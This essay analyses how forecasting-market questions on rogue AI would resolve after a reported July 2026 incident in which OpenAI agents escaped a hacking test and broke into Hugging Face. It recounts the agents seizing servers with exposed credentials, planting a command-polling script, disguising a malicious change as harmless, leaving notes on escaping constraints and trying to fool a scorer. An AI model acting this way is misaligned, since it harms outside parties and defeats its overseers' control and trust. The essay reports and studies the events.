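The July breach should settle 16014 as YES. Hugging Face confirmed that the access was unauthorised, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible and that it had not intended their actions. The reporting closely matches the question's title. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), published by the Associated Press, describes an AI that "acts on its own to hack another company". PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) repeats the phrase "without human guidance", apparently by chance. The question would settle as NO only on the strictest reading, which requires the AI to supply its own goal as well.

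There is no known ruling on question 16014, its mirror or question 34397, and no known probability for any of them after the breach. Metaculus can be slow to resolve questions, so the lack of a ruling doesn't show that anybody doubts the answer. For example, it left its question on Auto-GPT-style agents unresolved for more than two years after forecasting closed.

Question 34397 is harder, because its answer is a date and several are available.

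| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude enters a real organisation's systems | April 2026 | July 30 | Its instructions said it had no internet access |
| OpenAI agents use strangers' exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face | May 26 | August | The credentials were already public |
| OpenAI agents take administrator control of the package server | June 26 | August | The server was OpenAI's, and the agents were allowed to use it |
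| OpenAI agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | July 11 | July 16, with OpenAI named on July 21 | OpenAI had set them a hacking test |

April seems the best answer if the question's title is read literally. Claude was supposed to be in a closed exercise but reached a real organisation's systems, and the title doesn't require it to have known this or to have acted independently. The objections to counting the July breach are weaker, but the question is about the first such event, and an administrator should not skip an earlier one merely because a later one was more dramatic. An administrator who reads the criteria as requiring some form of independence would have more reason to choose July 11.

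The November 2025 forecast had a lower quartile of April 8, 2027. Every date in the table is earlier than that, and July 11 is more than two years before the median. One early event doesn't prove the forecast was bad, since a quarter of events should fall before the lower quartile. But the same community had put the chance of a break-in before 2033 at 95%, so it was confident that one would happen but far off about when.

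### Whether the agents took model weights

*…but have the weights left the server?*, a post written after the breach, demanded that OpenAI prove no copy of the model was running on someone else's computer. Its writer did not think such a copy was likely but objected to treating the incident as over without evidence. Metaculus opened a question on almost the same point, whether the agents in the July incident exfiltrated any OpenAI model weights (question 45467, *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"*). It stood at 7% with 14 forecasters on September 9, 2026.

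The known evidence favours NO. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, and a copy of their own weights would not have helped with that. The files they are known to have taken were also fairly small. One of the larger ones was 731 megabytes, while a large model's weights can fill a terabyte, almost 1,400 times as much. OpenAI locked down the prototype's weights by July 23, and later moved them to restricted storage and began changing the encryption keys. This was a sensible precaution, but new keys protect only the copies OpenAI still has.

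The evidence is thinnest for July 19, when agents gained full control of a group of machines in OpenAI's network and obtained tokens for the service that stores its secrets. METR's inquiry did not cover that day, so outsiders depend on OpenAI's account of it. The agents ran on a different internal model, and OpenAI treats their actions as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. If these agents had taken weights, forecasters could have argued over whether they belonged to the "swarm".

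The word "confirmed" also lowers the forecast. If a real theft has an even chance of being confirmed by the end of 2026, and there is no chance of a false confirmation, then 7% implies a 14% chance that the agents took weights. If only one theft in five would be confirmed in time, it implies 35%. The fourteen forecasters probably did not believe anything like 35%, but a 7% forecast is consistent with it.

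A broader Manifold market, *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of*, had been much higher before the breach, at 41% with 36 traders in May 2026. It covers the theft of model weights from four developers before 2027, and the developer only has to believe that an attacker stole them. One automated trader put the chance at 18% and bet on NO. The criteria don't specify who must carry out the attack, so a model that stole its own weights would arguably count, if a company can be said to have "suffered" a cyberattack by a model it was testing.

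OpenAI published its technical report two weeks before the 7% forecast. Unless the company revises that report, confirmation would have to come from someone else with access to the records, such as the state attorneys general who have told OpenAI to preserve them. There is no known ruling on question 45467, which was still open on September 9.

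## One breach read under each question's wording

Whether OpenAI's agents "went rogue" in July 2026 depends heavily on how the question is worded. The table applies thirteen wordings to their attack on Hugging Face. For the five markets that had already reached their deadlines, the last column gives any known ruling, then the answer the same wording would have produced with a later deadline. The open questions have no known ruling, clarification or dispute from after July 21, when OpenAI named its models.

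| Question | Who decides | Intent required? | Test settings excluded? | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vluzko, "rogue AI" incident by 2029 | Creator | No plan needed, but the harmful aim must be spontaneous | No | Significant harm, or an attempt | No known ruling; YES |
| cash, resisting shutdown by end of 2024 | Creator | Yes, to resist shutdown | Yes, if staged to provoke it | Concrete steps in the real world | Resolved NO, January 1, 2025; breach also NO |
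| AlexMizrahi, AI malware before 2025 | Creator | No | Yes, if the owners consent | Chain of three computers | Resolved NO, January 6, 2025; breach also NO |
| Metaculus 31330, self-replication before 2030 | Administrators | No | Not expressly | 50 devices, 10 of them elsewhere | No known ruling; NO |
| HenriThunberg, Toews's forecast for 2025 | Columnist | Yes, a goal of the AI's own | Yes, by his usage | Any real incident | Toews marked it wrong, December 2025; breach probably YES |
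| ProjectVictory, cybersecurity incident by a misaligned agent in 2025 | Creator | Yes, with proof of malice | Test equipment only | Sensitive data or protected systems | No known ruling; breach leans YES |
| PierreS, Clawdbot exfiltration by end of February 2026 | Creator | No | No | Data sent to a remote host | No known ruling; wrong software, otherwise YES under the criteria |
| waterlilly, loss of control in 2026 | Creator | No, but misuse is excluded | No | Over $100 million | No known ruling; NO on known figures |
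| OlegEterevsky, AI disaster | Creator | No | No known exclusion | $1 billion or 100 deaths | No known ruling on the breach; NO |
| cc6, restricted systems by 2045 | Creator or moderators, using official findings | No, but no human may order the break-in | Simulated targets; the AI must be "deployed" | Serious breach of a high-risk system | No known ruling; NO so far |
| FRI, shutdown after power-seeking by 2050 | Metaculus administrators; creator on Manifold | No | No | Developer disables an AI that cost $5 million | No known ruling; YES |
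| Metaculus 16014, unauthorized access before 2033 | Administrators | "Independently" | Unknown | Reported access | No known ruling; YES |
| Metaculus 45467, stolen weights before 2027 | Administrators | No | No | Any OpenAI weights, confirmed | Open on September 9, 2026; NO so far |

### A harmful goal or unexpected skill?

vluzko excludes models that merely turn out more capable than intended, and asks about harmful goals that arise spontaneously. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to fool a scorer, so their reason for doing it grew out of a task that OpenAI had set.

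This looks a little like vluzko's student, who deliberately trains an AI to escape toy sandboxes and then sees it escape a real one. According to OpenAI, the main model's training overlapped with the period when agents could reach the internet through the package server and leave notes for one another. Training may therefore have taught it some of the habits it used in July. Unlike the student, OpenAI did not do this deliberately. It was training for persistence and collaboration between agents, neither of which is harmful in itself.

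vluzko's reason for excluding the student also works against a NO. The surprise in that example is the AI's skill, while Epoch AI had expected the skill and singled out the models' choice to use it on a real company. The instructions pointed the other way, since they told each agent to exploit one specified vulnerability and warned that it would fail if it used another method. METR reports that agents joined an attack they recognised as unethical because they thought the research into cheating would be useful and because they were inclined to help their peers.

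A trader holding NO can still argue that the agents had nothing against Hugging Face. Scientific American quotes Alan Woodward, one of several experts who objected to the word "rogue", as answering "No" when asked whether this was really running amok. But vluzko doesn't require hostility. One of the examples vluzko counts is an assistant that installs a rootkit so that it can't be turned off, and that assistant may also just be trying to finish its work. Another example, output that lets arbitrary code run on a chatbot's own servers, closely resembles what happened on July 9, before the agents reached Hugging Face, when an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox.

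People also disagreed about whether the missing safeguards mattered. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader compared the test to locking an expert lockpicker in a room full of practice locks and being surprised when he picks the lock on the door. Another thought that turning off the guardrails had made the test invalid as evidence about alignment, but was unsure whether OpenAI had switched off separate filters or used a model without the usual training against harm. METR says that, as far as it understands, the main model was neither a "helpful-only" model, which would lack that training, nor one built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. OpenAI had switched off the filters for hacking. This is a good reason to blame OpenAI, but vluzko's criteria make no exception for careless testing.

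YES is therefore the better ruling, and the size of the harm matters less because vluzko counts attempts. The same evidence would also have been strong evidence of the unambiguous malice that ProjectVictory required, a standard WilliamGunn thought nothing could ever meet. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as harmless. METR calls this "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive". Such a judgment was possible because the agents' reasoning was recorded, and few earlier incidents had left a comparable record.

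Toews would probably have had to concede too, even under the stricter standard of his 2025 review, because these agents had read instructions that ruled out what they did. According to AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company*, OpenAI called the breach the first genuine AI safety incident. Toews's prediction used almost exactly the same phrase, but the breach came a year too late to fulfil it.

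### "Deployed" and "high-risk"

cc6's market has several conditions, and the breach clearly meets only some of them. Nobody told the agents to break into Hugging Face, and the target was real. But the AI also had to be "deployed", which cc6 explains as "used in the real world, not just a lab demo".

The main model was a research prototype used by only a few OpenAI staff, and METR attributes about 95% of the agents to it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public. One of those agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and obtained temporary credentials, and another read ten protected rows of a private dataset. A trader could therefore argue that a deployed model committed part of the breach. Another could reply that cc6 wrote "system", and that OpenAI ran Sol without the filters, standing instructions and automatic review that its customers' version has.

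cc6's exclusion for red-team tests slightly favours the first argument. It covers tests on "fake or fully simulated systems", which implies that a test that spills over into somebody's real computers can count. If the word "deployed" excluded everything under evaluation, Manifold's text would hardly need that exclusion.

The target is a bigger obstacle to counting this breach under cc6, which requires a system with restricted access because its misuse could cause serious harm. The examples include power grids, weapons files and secret stores of severe hacking tools, and the list begins with "such as", so other systems could qualify. The agents took two private files belonging to CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. If those files held working attacks on important software, they might count as a store of hacking tools, but there is no known evidence that they did. Access to a website's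 servers and datasets is serious for the owner but is not high-risk in cc6's sense.

A trader might cite the OECD, since cc6 accepts an international organisation's judgment of how serious a breach was. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* classes the event as an "AI incident" and as disruption of critical infrastructure. But the explanation is marked as AI-generated, and the page carries a notice that its contents don't represent the OECD's official views. It would be a strange basis for settling a market on what officials had concluded, because it's possible that no official wrote the text.

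Official findings may still come before the market closes in 2045. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) mentions FBI involvement, and OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) mentions an investigation by Alabama, though opening an investigation isn't a finding. If the three conditions are independent, a trader who gives the "deployed" condition a 60% chance, the "high-risk" condition 20% and a sufficiently strong official statement 50% would put the chance that this breach settles the market YES at 6%.

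### Was there $100 million in damage?

waterlilly's conditions on loss of control are easy to meet, because the agents evaded oversight and OpenAI calls their actions unintended. The money is the problem. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that the attack required an emergency response but did no major damage to Hugging Face's systems or customers. No estimate of the total cost is known.

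According to ThreatCluster's *OpenAI's AI Model Hacks Hugging Face, Prompting Calls for Transparency* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive demanded $100 million in computing resources from OpenAI. That amount is for future help and doesn't measure a loss. Even if OpenAI had provided it and a judge had accepted it as damages, it would not have met the market's requirement of more than $100 million.

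The documented costs are mostly for labour. Hugging Face replaced credentials, tightened its server controls and hired outside forensic specialists, while OpenAI rebuilt a compromised cluster of machines. If 200 people worked on all this for a month at $30,000 each, the labour would cost $6 million. METR's investigators also used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, but including that amount wouldn't change the answer either.

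A more promising argument for YES is that abandoning the prototype could be very expensive, since it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. But OpenAI chose to stop, kept the weights, and is not known to have reported a loss. waterlilly's criteria require damage that is quantifiable and directly attributable to the AI, so on what is known, the answer is clearly NO.

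Manifold's market on a major company damaged by an AI agent requires that the company's own insiders activated the agent and that the company is worth over $10 billion. Hugging Face's losses don't count because its staff didn't activate the AI. OpenAI's losses might count, since its own agents took control of part of its network in a separate run on July 19. But the market's title requires "serious damage", and OpenAI reports no effect on its products or customers' data.

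### Copies and control scripts

There is no known evidence that any agent copied itself to another machine. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) describes the breach as an early case of an AI that has "gone rogue", but says the agents did not "exfiltrate themselves". Their weights kept running on OpenAI's machines. The number of agents isn't evidence of copying, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them in parallel.

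The agents left a small control script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results. Counting each installation as a copy would not satisfy question 31330, even on the broad reading under which an AI system can spread while its model stays where it is. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and the rented sandbox they used as a base brings the total to 42. That is short of the required 50, and only the sandbox belongs to another owner. The script also had no model to make its decisions, so calling it an AI would be a big stretch.

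AlexMizrahi's market would exclude it more simply, because the AI itself had to run on the machines it infected.

### Avoiding a shutdown

The breach meets two of cash's criteria that OpenAI's o1 did not. The agents acted in the real world, and nobody had designed the exercise to test whether they would resist being switched off. But there is no good evidence that they resisted.

Most of the agents stopped at the same moment on July 12, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest, and METR found several that noticed their credentials no longer worked. One decided to wait for the service to recover, and another considered telling its peers. Some agents had also set up scripts to report on the scorer after they had submitted their answers and stopped running, although this risked failing their own tasks. These scripts did nothing to keep the agents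 running. METR did not examine the final moments of the runs that ended on July 12, so it could have missed an attempt to keep going.

The best evidence on the other side is about escaping control. In June, an agent created a lasting user account on the package server, and in July agents got out again after OpenAI closed the earlier routes. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. One of Reuters' sources also said monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish a link to the breach. Even if there was a link, an agent can evade constraints without trying to prevent a shutdown, and cash required evidence pointing specifically to shutdown.

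The breach fits the Forecasting Research Institute's question much better, because that question is about whether a developer shuts down an AI that has sought power, and its list of power-seeking acts includes hacking. OpenAI told METR that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model after the incident. A model of that scale almost certainly cost more than $5 million to develop.

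The criteria list acts and don't require a particular motive, which weakens the NO argument that the agents wanted to fool a scorer and had no interest in power. Keeping the weights in storage is also a weak argument for NO, since disabling a system is enough. The case for YES is stronger here than for a routine retirement that happens to follow bad behaviour in a test, because OpenAI shut the model down in response to the hacking.

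If that reading is right, an event that superforecasters had given a 38% chance of happening by 2050 happened in 2026. It is unknown whether it raised the surveyed experts' estimates of extinction risk, as they had expected it would. The event may have been milder than the conflict they had in mind.

### A question about one incident

The only known question written in response to the breach is the one on stolen weights, Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…*. Its title doesn't include "rogue", "independently" or "loss of control", and there is no threshold for damage. The question presupposes the incident and is about one further fact.

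An older Manifold market on the same subject, *Will a major AI lab announce that*, is worded more broadly and covers thefts from any of four developers. In May 2026, an automated trader considered a case in which somebody had gained unauthorized access to an early version of Claude Mythos, and called it a "clean miss" because Anthropic had said explicitly that nobody took the weights. Both questions can distinguish access to a model from theft of its weights, but the Manifold market could resolve YES if human hackers stole the weights, while the Metaculus question requires the swarm itself to have taken them.

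The narrower wording gives a judge fewer decisions to make, though "confirmed" and "swarm" are still open to interpretation. It also makes the question less useful for learning about future incidents, because an agent stealing another company's weights in October would not change how the question resolves.

### Who would judge the breach, and how

A market's creator can settle it fastest. vluzko could have done so within a day of OpenAI's announcement, or waited for METR's report in August and made a better-informed decision. But traders could not know whether vluzko would side with Woodward or with Scott Alexander.

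If vluzko had stopped using Manifold and gave no ruling, the decision would pass to moderators, three of whom must agree unless the answer is obvious. If each independently had an 80% chance of favouring YES, all three would choose YES 51% of the time and NO less than 1% of the time. In the remaining 48% or so, they would disagree and the market would resolve N/A, so a trader who was right about the breach would get only a refund, even if two of the three moderators favoured YES.

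Moderators also hear appeals while the facts are still coming in. Manifold's *Did DOGE cause a data breach during 2025?* concerns the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and left the answer to its creator's judgment. A trader linked to a January 2026 news report and complained to the moderators that someone had settled the market incorrectly and too early. An undated copy of the page shows it trading at 10% with 125 traders, so someone may have reopened it, but the outcome of the appeal is unknown. The creator had said the market could settle at a percentage if a breach was certain but its cause was not. vluzko's market has no such clause, but Manifold creators can settle at a percentage without one.

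A columnist like Toews rules on a known schedule, and by December he would have had five months of evidence about a July breach. But he answers to his readers, not to traders, and traders can't ask him in August to clarify a standard. His 2025 review also showed that he could tighten the standard when he applied it.

Official bodies can see evidence that none of these judges can, and the FBI can demand records that OpenAI would not show a Manifold user. But official bodies may have no reason to publish anything. AEI points out that the breach would not have triggered reporting under the AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. If the two companies had kept quiet, a market like cc6's could have stayed at NO despite a real breach, because no official had described the breach.

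Metaculus administrators are slower than most Manifold creators but more predictable, because they apply the written criteria strictly. Many Manifold users rely on them indirectly through mirror markets, where the judge copies the Metaculus ruling. How closely a mirror follows the original depends on what its creator promised.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* has the strictest arrangement, because the mirror automatically takes the result Metaculus gives the original. If Metaculus ruled NO on a question like 16014 because it read "independently" very strictly, a mirror with this clause would also resolve NO, no matter how many of its traders disagreed. They would have little basis for an appeal, because the market's terms require it to copy Metaculus's ruling. If Metaculus annulled the original, the mirror would presumably resolve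 N/A, although the text doesn't cover that case.

Even this mirror could diverge from Metaculus, because its description encourages trusted users to settle it early if the outcome is "known and unambiguous". A user who thought the breach was unambiguous could have settled such a market YES in July, and Metaculus could then have ruled NO months later. The description doesn't specify which result would stand in that case, or what happens if Metaculus corrects a ruling after the mirror has settled.

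Haiku's mirror of question 31330 comes with a promise to follow Metaculus, so a contested ruling should carry over as long as Haiku or a moderator applies it. The mirror of 16014 is the least closely tied to Metaculus because it came with no such promise. If each judge independently has a 90% chance of ruling YES on the breach, the chance that 16014 and its mirror settle differently is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.
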